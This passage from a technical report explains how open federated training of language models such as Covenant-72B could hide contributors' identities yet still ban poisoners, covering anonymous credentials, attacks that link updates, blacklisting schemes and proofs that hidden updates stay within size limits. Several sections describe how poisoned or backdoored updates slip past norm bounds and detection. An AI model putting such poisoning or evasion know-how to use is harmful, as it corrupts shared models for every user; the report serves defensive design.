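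To send an update, Ana proves that one of the commitments on the board is hers. The proof uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. With 512 commitments, nine steps connect each one to the final value. Ana proves that she knows the contents of a commitment and the steps from it to the final value, without revealing either. Her anonymity set is therefore everyone who has registered, including people who skip the round.

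She also encrypts the update so that a committee can add up encrypted updates without opening them. The committee members add random noise and jointly decrypt only the total. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi prove that even an attacker who controls the coordinator, a minority of the committee and all but two of the contributors can do hardly better than chance at telling which of those two sent an update.

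The membership proofs are fast. Making one took 0.8 seconds with 16 contributors and 1.25 seconds with 512, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. Encryption adds much more time and data. For the largest model tested, with 832,000 parameters, an update grew from 1.6 MB to 124 MB, or about 150 bytes per parameter, and with 512 contributors a committee member needed more than eight minutes per round. With 16 contributors and a blockchain as the bulletin board, a whole round is estimated to take about 70 seconds. At 150 bytes per parameter, one update to a model of Covenant-72B's size would be nearly 11,000 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mb/s, the limit that Lidin and colleagues assumed for their contributors, would take nine days.

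The random masks described earlier increase an update's size far less. But in the usual version, contributors have to agree on secrets with each other, so they need some way to recognise one another during the round.

*AnoFel* offers little protection against a poisoner who has managed to register. The signature on the dataset is supposed to keep out people with invented or poisoned data, and Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi assume that everyone then trains honestly. The membership proof does not limit a contributor to one update per round, because it is tied to a signing key and the contributor creates a new key for each update. A round pseudonym would enforce that limit. Dishonest training is harder to rule out, and Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi suggest that contributors might one day prove in zero knowledge that they had computed their updates correctly.

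They also leave hiding network addresses to a separate system, such as a mixnet. They note that contributors who skip a round would then have to send dummy traffic, and that the committee would need a private way to exclude it from the total.

### Recognising a contributor by its updates

Encrypting updates makes poison harder to detect, so *A Security-Friendly Privacy Solution for Federated Learning* (Karakoç, Karaçay and colleagues, 2022) lets the coordinator read each update but hides who sent it. Contributors pass each update among themselves for a random number of hops before it reaches the coordinator. In every round, the coordinator blindly signs one single-use key per contributor, which stops anyone from sending two updates or altering somebody else's.

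Their security arguments cover the route and the signatures, but not what the coordinator might learn from the update itself. A contributor who always trains on articles about ice hockey will tend to send similar updates, because a layer's gradient depends on its inputs. If the coordinator can recognise the similarity, it can link the updates without an address or a pseudonym.

In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) tested how well this works. They trained a small GPT-2-type language model with 20 simulated contributors, each with newsgroup posts on a single topic. In every round, a trusted shuffler removed the names from the updates and mixed them up. The attacker used the gradients of one layer to measure the angle between every update in one round and every update in the next, then chose the pairing with the greatest total similarity. Repeating this from round to round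 produced 20 chains of updates, each presumed to come from one contributor.

After ten rounds, every chain was correct. A second test used conversations written by 70 different people, whose updates were harder to tell apart. There the attack reached a purity of 0.50, against 0.15 for random guessing. (Purity is the share of updates that belong to the most common sender in their group. It is well above 1 in 70 for random guessing because some updates from the same sender land together by luck.)

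Xu and colleagues then tried differential privacy as a defence. Each contributor first shrinks any gradient above a set length, known as clipping, and then adds random noise. These are the results for the 20 newsgroup contributors with the strictest of the three clipping limits they tried:

| Defence | Purity of the attacker's groups |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Clipping only | 1.00 |
| Clipping and noise of strength 0.5 | 0.69 |
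| Clipping and noise of strength 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Random guessing, for comparison | 0.21 |

The noise works, but at these strengths training needed about three times as many iterations and each pass took about four times as long. With noise of strength 1.5, the model eventually began to get worse.

Twenty contributors with one topic each are easy to attack, and the most successful attack also required everyone to take part in every round. Xu and colleagues expect it to work less well when participation varies. Their other methods don't need full participation, but the better of them reached only 0.25 on the 20 newsgroup contributors. The attack gets easier as the shared model changes less between rounds. When they made the coordinator's step size a hundred times smaller, purity rose from 0.53 to 1.00, so contributors may be most exposed near the end of training, when steps are usually small.

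Noise protects less well if contributors choose different amounts of it. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) studied systems in which each contributor picks its own noise level and declares it, so that the coordinator can give noisier updates less weight. The coordinator can also use the declared levels to train a program that removes some of the noise, and then match the cleaned updates by their angles. The paper found that the coordinator could link updates across rounds this way even after a shuffler had hidden the senders. Contributors who had added the least noise were the easiest to follow.

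Their defence is to shuffle the individual numbers as well. Suppose that three contributors with similar noise levels send the updates (2, 7), (5, 1) and (1, 4). A trusted shuffler might pass on (5, 4), (1, 7) and (2, 1). The columns still add up to 8 and 12, but no row is anyone's real update. In their experiments, this brought linking close to random guessing while the model remained about as good. But it also defeats the purpose of leaving updates readable, because the coordinator can no longer judge an update as a whole. It can still spot an extreme number in a column, but a suspicious row has no single sender to ban.

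Feng and colleagues also found that participants who opened the fragments could still find traces of the sender in them. The traces were harder to find when participants shared only part of each update or had similar data. Both conditions held to some extent in Covenant-72B, where contributors sent a small fraction of the values in their updates and trained mostly on general web text.

Yet Covenant-72B also had a check that would undo much of this. To catch people who copied others' updates, the validator tested whether an update improved the model more on the data it had assigned to the sender than on other data. A coordinator could use the same test to identify an anonymous sender by trying the update on each contributor's assigned data and seeing where it helped most. An anonymous run would have to assign data to each round's pseudonyms instead of to known contributors, and change the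 assignments every round.

### How momentum links successive updates

An update can identify its sender even if everyone trains on the same kind of data. All it takes is for some of the randomness in one update to carry over into the next, which is what happens with momentum. Momentum is a running average of a contributor's gradients, and some defences against poisoning have contributors send it in place of the latest gradient because it fluctuates less. In round t, a contributor with gradient gₜ sends

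mₜ = b · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − b) · gₜ,

where b is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9.

Suppose that each gradient consists of a part common to all contributors and some noise, which comes from the particular examples that the contributor happened to draw. The noise nₜ is independent from round to round and has variance σ² in each coordinate. If zₜ is the noise in the message mₜ, then

zₜ = b · zₜ₋₁ + (1 − b) · nₜ.

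After many rounds the variance of zₜ settles at a constant V. Because zₜ₋₁ and nₜ are independent, V = b²V + (1 − b)²σ², which gives

V = σ² · (1 − b) / (1 + b).

The covariance of zₜ and zₜ₋₁ is bV, since the new noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing by the variance V gives a correlation of b. For two messages k rounds apart, the correlation is bᵏ.

With b = 0.9, momentum removes about 95% of the noise variance, but the remaining noise is mostly the same as in the previous round. The coordinator can subtract the round's average from every message to remove the common part, and compare what is left. The noise of two different contributors has a correlation near zero, typically within about 1/√d for d independent coordinates. For a million coordinates, that is 0.001, compared with 0.9 for two successive messages from the same contributor. Real coordinates are not independent, but even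 if a million of them behaved like only a thousand independent ones, chance correlations would be around 0.03. Messages from the same contributor twenty rounds apart would still have a correlation of 0.12.

Adding privacy noise to the gradients before averaging them does not help, because momentum carries that noise over too. Adding fresh noise to each finished message lowers the correlation, but a lot of it is needed. With an added variance of 9V, the correlation is still 0.09, which is ninety times the typical chance value for a million independent coordinates.

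Xu and colleagues left momentum out of their experiments and note that an attack would need to handle it specially to avoid false matches. The calculation above depends on each contributor keeping its own running average and on the coordinator removing what the averages have in common.

Contributors to Covenant-72B did not send momentum, but the method they used for their 30 local steps keeps a running average with b = 0.9 per step. If a contributor carried this average from one round to the next, the simple model above gives a correlation of about 0.2 between the noise in successive full updates. Compression would obscure some of this correlation, because a contributor sends only a few of its values, often in different positions each time. Contributors could also reset the average at the start of each round, though this might slow training.

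### What secure aggregation hides

With secure aggregation, the coordinator has no individual messages to compare. Successive sums are still correlated, but the correlation doesn't reveal who sent what as long as the same people take part every time.

If Ben drops out, the difference between the last sum with him and the first without him is his last message, minus the changes in everyone else's messages. With 24 contributors and b = 0.9, the noise in those changes has a total variance of 23 × 2 × (1 − 0.9) × V = 4.6V, compared with V for the noise in Ben's message. The difference therefore has a correlation of 1/√5.6, or about 0.42, with the noise in Ben's message, which the coordinator was never meant to see. If he comes back with the same running average, the sum will jump in a similar direction, and the coordinator can guess that the person who returned is the one who left.

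*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) presents an attack that goes further, using the sums from many rounds to work out who took part in each and then separating the sums into individual users' updates. Attacks that recover data from updates usually work less well on sums of more than a hundred updates, and separating the sums removes this protection.

Keeping the group fixed for long periods would prevent such comparisons, but open runs depend on people being able to join and leave. Another option is to add noise to the sum, as the committee in *AnoFel* does. That noise is meant to hide single records in a dataset, and hiding a contributor's whole update would generally take more noise. Even this amount lowered accuracy on the hardest of three image tasks from 44.1% to 32.9% with 256 contributors.

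## How anonymous blacklists work

In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, a single proof kept Ben out after his pseudonym had expired. The idea comes from websites. Tor hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, and some people have used it to deface Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia could not tell the vandals from other Tor users, so it blocked all Tor users from editing. From the mid-2000s, cryptographers designed anonymous blacklists to shut out only the vandals.

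In an anonymous blacklisting system, a website or other service corresponds to the coordinator, its users to contributors, and their visits to updates. In *Formalizing Anonymous Blacklisting Systems*, Henry and Goldberg survey these systems and find that all of them have a list of registered users and a blacklist. Visitors must show that they are registered and not banned, without revealing anything else.

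### What a blacklist should guarantee

Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007), in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, define blacklistability as a service's ability to ban the person behind any visit it has accepted and keep that person out until it lifts the ban. Henry and Goldberg add that banned users must not be able to get in by working together, for instance by combining parts of their credentials.

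Anonymity means that the service learns whether a visitor is banned and nothing else about who it is. Cryptographers make this exact with a game. An attacker, who may be running the service, picks two users who are not banned. A coin toss decides which of them visits, and the attacker guesses. The system is anonymous if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + ε,

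where ε is negligibly small. Unlinkability has a similar game, in which the attacker sees two visits and guesses whether the same user made both.

A banned user's earlier actions must stay as unlinkable as they were before the ban, a property cryptographers call backward unlinkability. Ben's update in round 1, for example, stayed unlinkable.

Non-frameability protects honest users from undeserved bans. Anyone who is not on an honest service's blacklist can always get in, and no group of other people can get them blacklisted. Henry and Goldberg's version does not cover a dishonest authority in charge of bans, or an attacker who shares the victim's identity in the system. The second exception matters if the system identifies people by internet address, because a whole university may share one.

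Users should also be able to check whether they are banned before they reveal anything. Otherwise a dishonest service could pretend to accept a banned user and track what they do.

### Group signatures and the power to name

In 1991, Chaum and van Heyst proposed group signatures, a simpler way to hold anonymous people accountable. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf. Everyone can check that some member signed it, but only a manager with a special key can tell which one. If contributors signed their updates this way, the coordinator could send a poisoned update to the manager, who would identify Ben as the sender.

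The manager could name Ana just as easily. She has to trust the manager to judge complaints fairly, never to open her signatures out of curiosity, and to protect the key from theft. A later variant, traceable signatures, lets the manager release a key that identifies one member's signatures without exposing anyone else's. But the key identifies all of that member's signatures, including those from before the offence.

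An anonymous blacklist lets a service ban a user without anyone learning their name. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011) point out in *Nymble* that this also changes what a service can ban people for. The service can use its own judgement, as Wikipedia does when it decides that an edit is vandalism, because a mistaken ban blocks the user's access without exposing their past. If bans did expose it, the rules would have to define offences precisely, and users would have to worry about unfair judgements.

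RECAP tries to restrict the group manager's power instead. It runs the manager's software on trusted hardware, and the software opens a signature only if the signer has broken a contract both sides agreed to beforehand. Au, Tsang and colleagues (2011) object in *BLACR* that a program can't reliably recognise vandalism or a subtle disinformation campaign, so a person still has to decide.

### Nymble: two managers and a chain of tickets

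Nymble splits the manager's knowledge between two parties. Ana first connects directly to the pseudonym manager, which sees her internet address. It computes a pseudonym from the address, the date and a secret key, so the same address always gets the same pseudonym on a given day. She then connects through Tor to the nymble manager, shows the pseudonym, and names the website she wants to visit. The nymble manager sends her a set of tickets, one for each five-minute period of the day. The website accepts each ticket only once and only in its own period.

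With these settings, the linkability window is one day, divided into 288 periods. Tickets from different periods look unrelated, but the nymble manager makes them all from one chain of secret numbers called seeds. A function f turns each seed into the next, and a function g turns each seed into a ticket. Both functions are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

Nymble uses hash functions for f and g, but small numbers are enough to show the principle. Let f square the seed and take the remainder after division by 77. Let g raise 3 to the power of the seed and take the remainder after division by 101. If Ben's first seed is 6, his first five tickets are:

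| Period | Seed (secret) | Ticket (shown to the website) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 22 |
| 2 | 36 | 31 |
| 3 | 64 | 88 |
| 4 | 15 | 39 |
| 5 | 71 | 51 |

Suppose Ben defaces a page in period 2, using ticket 31, and the website complains in period 4. Every ticket carries an encrypted copy of its seed that only the nymble manager can open. The manager decrypts the seed in ticket 31, which is 36. It squares 36 twice to get 15, the seed for period 4, and gives 15 to the website. The website can now compute tickets 39 and 51 and reject them.

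The website cannot work out the tickets for periods 1 and 3. To go back one step, it would need the right one of the four square roots of 15 mod 77, which are 13, 20, 57 and 64. With numbers this small it could try them all, but nobody knows a practical way to find such roots when the modulus has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret. Ben's visit in period 3 therefore stays unlinkable, even though it came after the vandalism.

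The website has to show visitors its current blacklist, signed by the nymble manager, before they hand over a ticket. If Ben finds himself on it, he should leave, because a dishonest website could let him in and link his visits from period 4 on. If the website complains about two of Ben's tickets, the manager gives it his real seed the first time and a random number the second, so the website can't link both offences to one person.

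Every ban expires when the window ends, because internet addresses change hands and Tsang and colleagues did not want a new owner to lose access over a previous owner's vandalism. In a training run like Covenant-72B, a one-day window would cover just under 70 rounds, and Ben could start again the next day.

### What the managers can learn together

The pseudonym manager can link each address to its pseudonym, and the nymble manager can link each pseudonym to the websites its tickets are for. If their operators combine this information, they learn which websites each address visits.

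Henry, Henry and Goldberg (2010), in *Making a Nymbler Nymble using VERBS*, describe a more damaging form of collusion, between the nymble manager and a website. The nymble manager can recompute all the tickets, so the two can link all of a user's visits to that website. If the pseudonym manager also colludes, they can link the whole history to an internet address.

A training run has only one coordinator, so the two managers on their own would learn little more than that Ana takes part. If the nymble manager cooperates with the coordinator, they can link her updates. A coordinator that ran the nymble manager itself could link everyone's updates, whatever the tickets looked like.

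In exchange for this trust, users get a faster system. In tests on a laptop, the nymble manager made a day's tickets in about 9 milliseconds, and a website checked a ticket against a blacklist of 500 entries in less than 1 millisecond.

Nymbler, which Henry and colleagues propose, takes most of this power away from the nymble manager. Users make their own tickets and prove that they followed the rules, and the manager signs the tickets without seeing them. To ban someone, the manager has to solve a mathematical puzzle hidden in the offending ticket. The designers made the puzzle hard so that linking everybody would take too much computing time. They estimate that solving it for one ticket takes about 48 seconds on 32 processor cores. In Jack, a related system, the equivalent step takes 26 milliseconds, so a dishonest manager could do this for about 2,300 visits a minute.

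This deterrent depends on heavy traffic. In Covenant-72B, solving 24 contributors' puzzles at 48 seconds each would take 19 minutes, slightly less than a round. A curious manager could therefore have linked every update during the run. Henry and Goldberg suggest setting the difficulty according to how often the service needs to ban someone. If a run were likely to need at most one ban a day, each puzzle could take most of a day, and linking a single round's updates would take weeks.

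### BLAC: proving that no entry is yours

BLAC, the system in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, has no manager who can link visits. An issuer signs a secret number x, which only the user knows. At each visit the user picks a random string and hashes it together with the service's name to get a base b. The user then leaves a ticket consisting of the string and the number

t = bˣ.

The ticket is constructed like the round pseudonym H(round)ᵘ, except that the user picks a new base for every visit. The service stores the ticket with its record of the visit. If it later decides that the user misbehaved, it copies the ticket onto its blacklist.

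Suppose the blacklist has three entries, with bases b₁, b₂ and b₃ and numbers t₁, t₂ and t₃. A visitor then proves in zero knowledge that they know an x for which all of the following hold:

- the issuer signed x;
- t = bˣ;
- t₁ ≠ b₁ˣ, and t₂ ≠ b₂ˣ, and t₃ ≠ b₃ˣ.

The condition t = bˣ guarantees that the new ticket is genuine, so the service can ban this visitor later. The three inequalities mean that the visitor made none of the tickets on the list.

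A small example, again using remainders after division by 23, shows how someone can prove an inequality without revealing either side's secret. Ana's secret is 3, Ben's is 7, and the blacklist holds the pairs (2, 13), (3, 12) and (4, 9). The first pair is Ben's, since 2⁷ is 13 mod 23. For the second pair, Ana raises the first number, 3, to the power of her secret, also 3, and gets 4. She divides this by the pair's second number, 12, and gets 8, because 12 × 8 = 96, which is 4 mod 23. She then raises 8 to a random secret power, say 5, and sends the result, 16.

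The service only has to check that this number is not 1. If Ben tries the same with the first pair, he divides 13 by 13 and gets 1, and every power of 1 is 1. The service learns nothing else about Ana's secret from her 16, because any other secret that passes the test could have produced it with a suitable power. Ana also proves that she used the x in her credential, since otherwise Ben could do the calculation with somebody else's x.

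Ana has to repeat this for every entry. Each has its own base, and if she left one out, it might be the one she made. With n entries, the user computes about 2n powers and the service about n, on top of a fixed amount of work, and the proof gets one number longer with each entry. Tsang and colleagues measured the cost on a dual-core desktop computer:

| Entries on the blacklist | User's time | Service's time | Data exchanged |
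|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.01 s | 0.06 s | 0.8 KB |
| 100 | 0.18 s | 0.16 s | 27.7 KB |
| 400 | 0.73 s | 0.46 s | 108.6 KB |
| 1,600 | 2.85 s | 1.68 s | 431.8 KB |

With n entries on the blacklist, BLAC takes a total of about 0.06 + 0.0028n seconds per visit. A million entries would take about 47 minutes, and Henry and Goldberg consider BLAC impractical for most real applications.

BLAC suits a training run much better than a website, because a run receives few updates and each one already takes substantial resources. With 1,600 entries on the blacklist, the coordinator would need about 40 seconds to check 24 contributors, even on a desktop computer from 2007. The proofs would add less than half a megabyte to each 2 GB update. If Covenant-72B had blacklisted one update in every round, its list would have taken more than three weeks to reach 1,600 entries. The work BLAC requires grows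 linearly with the length of the list, which rules it out for Wikipedia but would hardly have slowed Covenant-72B.

BLAC lets the user pick the base, so Ben can open hundreds of sessions at once and misbehave in all of them, which also fills the blacklist and slows everyone else down. A training run would need to prevent this, which it could do by having the round determine the base.

At the same time, Brickell and Li developed a very similar system, EPID, to shut out security chips whose secret keys had leaked. EPID's proof is slightly faster than BLAC's but grows in the same way, and every user needs a security chip.

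### BLACR: scores instead of a single strike

In BLAC, one entry is enough for a ban. BLACR is more lenient. It gives each entry a score sᵢ, negative for bad behaviour and positive for good, and admits anyone whose total is high enough.

The service must not learn which scores belong to whom, so users put them into commitments. A commitment to the value v has the form gᵛhʳ, where g and h are public and the random r hides v. For each entry on the list, the user sends a commitment Cᵢ and proves that one of these statements is true, without saying which:

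- tᵢ ≠ bᵢˣ, and Cᵢ contains 0;
- tᵢ = bᵢˣ, and Cᵢ contains sᵢ.

Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them, since gᵛhʳ × gʷhˢ = gᵛ⁺ʷhʳ⁺ˢ. Anyone can multiply all the Cᵢ to get a commitment to the user's total. The user then proves that this total is above the threshold.

Suppose the list contains the scores −2, −5 and −2, and Ben made the first and last tickets. His commitments contain −2, 0 and −2, which add up to −4. If the limit is −5, he gets in, and the service doesn't learn whether he has any entries on the list. One more fault worth −2 would bring him to −6 and keep him out. Services can also keep separate totals for different kinds of behaviour, or count a repeat offence double.

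All this means the proof requires more computation. Au and colleagues estimate that an eight-core server could check 17 visitors a minute against a list of 1,000 entries, or 8 a minute against a list of 2,000, and that each visitor would wait five to ten seconds. At the slower rate, 24 contributors would keep the server busy for three minutes of a twenty-minute round.

BLAC and BLACR both let a service ban a user months after a visit. The service keeps every ticket, so it can add one to the blacklist or change its score later.

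### PEREA and PERM: checking only recent visits

PEREA, by several of the people behind BLAC, gives up some of this freedom to reduce the service's work. Users keep a queue of the tickets from their last K visits and prove that none of these is on the blacklist. The service condenses the blacklist into an accumulator, a single number that represents a whole set and lets a user prove that a ticket is not in it. The work of checking a visitor then depends on K, not on the length of the blacklist. Henry and colleagues quote 0.16 seconds per check when K is 30.

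The user must still do up to 7 milliseconds of work for each new entry, according to the same source. For a version of PEREA with scores, Au and colleagues report a user time of 97 seconds for 1,000 entries.

With this shortcut, a ticket drops out of the queue after K more visits, and the service can no longer ban anyone for it. With one update per round and a K of 30, the service would have had about ten and a half hours to ban a poisoner in Covenant-72B for a given update. With a K of 10, it would have had three and a half hours, too short to catch a backdoor that takes twelve rounds to show.

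*PERM* (Au and Kapadia, 2012) makes penalties last even after a ticket has dropped out of the queue. The service numbers all visits in order and judges them in the same order. Each user holds a record with their secret, a running score and the numbers of their last K visits. The service signs the record without seeing its contents. At the next visit, the user proves that the score is high enough and gets a signature on an updated record. A single-use serial number stops users from reusing an older record with a better score.

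Suppose K is 3, and Ben's record contains a score of 0 and the updates 41, 58 and 63. When he sends update 80, update 41 drops out. If the coordinator has given update 41 a score of −5 by then, the −5 is added to Ben's running score, which he carries into every later round. If the coordinator discovers the problem an hour later, Ben's score stays at 0. The coordinator can still raise scores late, because users will willingly come forward for an increase.

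Au and Kapadia estimated the time needed for a list with a million entries. A user needs 0.3 seconds with PERM, 38 minutes with PEREA even if only 2% of the list is new since the last visit, and 74 minutes with BLACR. For a K of 10, a server with eight cores could admit about ten PERM visitors a minute, which is far better than BLACR at this size. But Covenant-72B's list would have been thousands of times shorter, so PERM would have saved little time in return for its deadline.

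### Reusing old proofs

Most of a blacklist stays the same from one visit to the next, so proving everything again is mostly wasted effort. BLACR has an "express lane" for users who visited in the previous period. They show a token from that visit and prove only that they still qualify once the new entries are counted. If 2% of a million entries are new, the user's time falls from 74 minutes to 88 seconds. But the service learns that anyone in the express lane visited in the previous period, which shrinks their anonymity set.

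SNARKBlock avoids linking a user's visits to each other. It splits the blacklist into chunks, and users make and keep a separate proof for each chunk. If a list has 1,600 entries in chunks of 100, and twenty entries in the last chunk are new, the user redoes one proof and reuses the other fifteen. The user then combines all sixteen into a single proof that reveals nothing about the individual proofs. *Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that the work of combining them still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

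A more recent scheme, ALPACA, removes this growth too. Its users keep one proof that covers the whole list so far. When a new entry appears, they extend the proof by showing that the old one was valid and that the new entry isn't theirs. Signing in then takes the same amount of work however long the list is. But users of both schemes have to catch up with every entry added between visits, which Soler and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. On a large platform that bans thousands of people a day, this could keep a user's computer busy processing other people's bans. Contributors to a training run have powerful machines and would see far fewer bans, so this should be less of a problem for them.

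### Penalties that arrive after the session

*zk-promises* (2024) deals with the problem that made PERM's deadline necessary: users who hold their own records have no reason to add penalties to them. As in PERM, users prove that they change their private records only according to the rules. At each session, the user also gives the service a callback, a one-time means of sending an instruction to that record later. If the service discovers an offence after the session, it publicly posts the instruction, for example to subtract five points or ban the user, without needing to know whose record it affects.

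Users have to check for instructions regularly and apply those meant for them. Ben can't ignore the ones that penalise him, because to sign in again he must prove that he has checked recently and that his record still meets the service's conditions. The service can use a callback for as long as it remains valid, however many times Ben has visited since. A coordinator could therefore penalise a user for an update when the damage is discovered, provided the callback hasn't expired.

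### Honouring other services' bans

A poisoner banned from one project may move to another. BLAC can let services share their blacklists if users leave the service's name out of the hash, but sharing can reveal which other services a person has used. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, Wikipedia adds only YouTube's entries to its own list, so anyone it then turns away must have used YouTube.

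Soler and colleagues designed their scheme, Federated Anonymous Blocklisting, for sharing bans among many independent groups, called realms. Each realm keeps its own blacklist and decides which other realms' bans to honour. A user with the secret x has one fixed pseudonym in each realm, computed from x and the realm's public random number. To join a realm, the user shows that their pseudonym there is not banned. For each other realm that the new realm trusts, they also prove in zero knowledge that their pseudonym there is not banned, without revealing that pseudonym.

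This takes little computation because the user checks one pseudonym per realm rather than one ticket per entry. The amount of computation grows with the logarithm of a blacklist's maximum length, so doubling that length adds only one step. It grows in proportion to the number of trusted realms. Users also don't have to process new entries between visits.

A realm can link everything a member does there, as with any pseudonym that lasts for a whole project. The scheme was made for group chats, where members expect to recognise one another.

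A training run could avoid such links by treating every round as a new realm in which the bans from all earlier rounds still apply. Ana would have a different pseudonym in each round, and her proof would grow with the number of rounds in which the coordinator had banned someone. This would help if each round had many bans. In a run as small as Covenant-72B, where any one round would presumably have few bans, there would be nearly as many rounds to check as entries, and the scheme would lose most of its advantage over BLAC.

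### The systems compared

For a small run where each update takes a lot of compute to produce, the most useful property in the table below is probably support for late bans, which BLAC and BLACR already offer with acceptable overhead. All the systems also need someone to limit how many credentials each person can get.

| System | Who must be trusted not to link or name honest users | What a ban reveals | How the cost grows | How late a ban can come |
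|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group signatures | The manager | The user's name, to the manager | One query to the manager per visit | Any time |
| Nymble | The nymble manager; for names, also the pseudonym manager | Later visits in the same window, if the user ignores the ban | Checking a ticket costs the same for any list | Before the window ends, for example within a day |
| Nymbler | The nymble manager, though linking costs it a set amount of work per ticket | As in Nymble | As in Nymble, with more work to make tickets | As in Nymble |
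| BLAC and EPID | Nobody | That someone on the list was refused | In proportion to the list | Any time |
| BLACR | Nobody | That someone's score was too low | In proportion to the list | Any time |
| PEREA | Nobody | That someone on the list was refused | With K for the service, with the list for the user | Within the user's next K visits |
| PERM | Nobody | That someone's score was too low | With K | Within the user's next K visits |
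| SNARKBlock | Nobody | That someone on the list was refused | In proportion to the list, but users can keep old proofs | Any time |
| ALPACA | Nobody | That someone on the list was refused | Signing in costs the same for any list; each new entry means work between visits | Any time |
| zk-promises | Nobody | That someone's record did not meet the conditions | With the number of callbacks the user has open | While the callback is valid |
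| Federated Anonymous Blocklisting | Nobody across realms; each realm can link its own members' actions | Nothing new within the realm, which could already link the user's actions | With the logarithm of the maximum list length, and in proportion to the number of trusted realms | Any time |

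## What counts as evidence that an update is poisoned

All of these blacklists start from a complaint and only enforce somebody's decision that a visit was abusive. Wikipedia's editors can judge an edit by reading the page. A coordinator receives an update of up to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they will improve the model or plant a backdoor in it.

The coordinator can look for three kinds of evidence. An update may break a rule that a machine can check, such as a size limit or a ban on sending two updates in one round. It may look suspicious because its numbers are unusual or because a model that includes it behaves oddly. Or the trained model may turn out to be damaged long after the harmful update was sent. A broken rule is the strongest evidence because anyone can repeat the check and get the same answer, but a careful poisoner won't break any rules.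 Acting on suspicious updates catches more poisoners but also implicates honest contributors. Damage to the trained model proves that something went wrong but doesn't show who caused it.

### Checking the size of a hidden update

The most common rule limits the sum of an update's squared entries:

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² ≤ B.

The square root of this sum is the update's norm, or length, so engineers call the rule a norm bound. Suppose B is 16 and Ana's update is (3, −1, 2). The squares 9, 1 and 4 add up to 14, so her update passes. An attacker who wants to outweigh everyone else in the average might send (30, −10, 20). That update fails because its squares add up to 1,400.

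If the coordinator can read the updates, it can compute this sum itself. Under secure aggregation, each contributor has to prove that its hidden update is small enough. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues built a system for this in *RoFL* (2021). A contributor commits to every entry and to its square, using commitments that let the coordinator add up hidden values, as in BLACR. The contributor then proves in zero knowledge that each square matches its entry and that the squares add up to less than the limit. If the proof fails, the coordinator discards the update and flags its sender.

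The proof needs one more step, because cryptographic arithmetic works with remainders. Suppose the system takes remainders after division by 101. The squares of (10, 1, 0) add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 0, so this oversized update would look like an empty one. RoFL therefore also requires contributors to prove that each entry is small. With B = 16, no honest entry can be above 4 or below −4. The squares of three such entries add up to at most 48, which is less than 101, so the remainder is the true sum. Checking a random sample of entries would not be enough, since a single oversized entry can make the remainder misleadingly small.

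Proving something about every entry takes a lot of work. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by splitting each update between two servers. Each server gets a random-looking share of every entry, and the two shares add up to the real value. The contributor first proves that the sum of squares leaves a remainder between 0 and B when divided by 101, so the true sum must be either at most B or at least 101. To tell these cases apart, the protocol multiplies each entry by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. For (3, −1, 2), the total is always between −6 and 6. For (10, 1, 0), it is at least 9 or at most −9 unless the 10 is multiplied by 0, so the protocol repeats the test with new random numbers.

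For an update with 10 million entries, PINE adds 0.13% to the data a contributor sends, compared with more than 1,500% for earlier methods of the same type. With the settings used for these figures, the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest update is no more than about one in 10¹⁵. However, contributors must trust the two servers not to pool their shares.

A ban also requires knowing whose update broke the rule. In the masking example near the start, three contributors held 2, 5 and 1 and sent 15, 1 and −8. Suppose the second contributor subtracts 11 instead of the agreed 10, and so sends 0 instead of 1. The total is now 7 instead of 8, although all three hidden updates are within any reasonable limit. The coordinator can detect that the masks do not cancel, but cannot tell whether the first or the second contributor used the wrong one.

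*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) describes two protocols for this problem. ACORN-detect detects cheating and stops the round, but it doesn't identify the cheater, so the coordinator has nothing to blacklist. In ACORN-robust, both members of a pair commit to the mask they share. If one of them is honest, the coordinator can identify the cheater and remove its update from the sum. This takes extra rounds of messages, and the security proof assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol.

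*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any rule that its designers can write down as a calculation, and it also removes updates that fail. With 100 contributors, a tenth of them poisoning, it trained a model to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as without an attack, in 2.4 seconds per iteration. But the contributors share the checking among themselves, so the traffic grows with the square of their number. Bell and colleagues compared the data each contributor would send to prove a limit on every entry, with 1,000 contributors and about 262,000 entries:

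| System | Data sent per contributor |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

Even ACORN is far too slow for a large language model. A laptop takes up to 80 seconds to run ACORN-detect on an update with 250,000 entries. Covenant-72B has 288,000 times as many parameters, so checking a full update would take the laptop almost nine months. A machine a thousand times faster would still need more than six hours. Checks on hidden updates are more realistic for fine-tuning, where contributors often train only a small add-on to the model.

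### Harmful updates that pass

The update (3, −1, 2) passed the check, but it could still be poisoned. Suppose that honest updates in this round are all close to (3, −1, 0), and that the third parameter affects the model only when the input contains an attacker's trigger. The 2 is then a backdoor, but the sum of squares is still 14. The update (−3, 1, −2) has the same sum of squares and moves the model in the opposite direction. A norm bound limits how far one update can move the model, but not in which direction.

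This limit stops some attacks. Lycklama and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, with 30 and 40 contributors per round. Without a limit, one attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round. A suitable limit stopped every version of this attack they tried, including those designed with the limit in mind.

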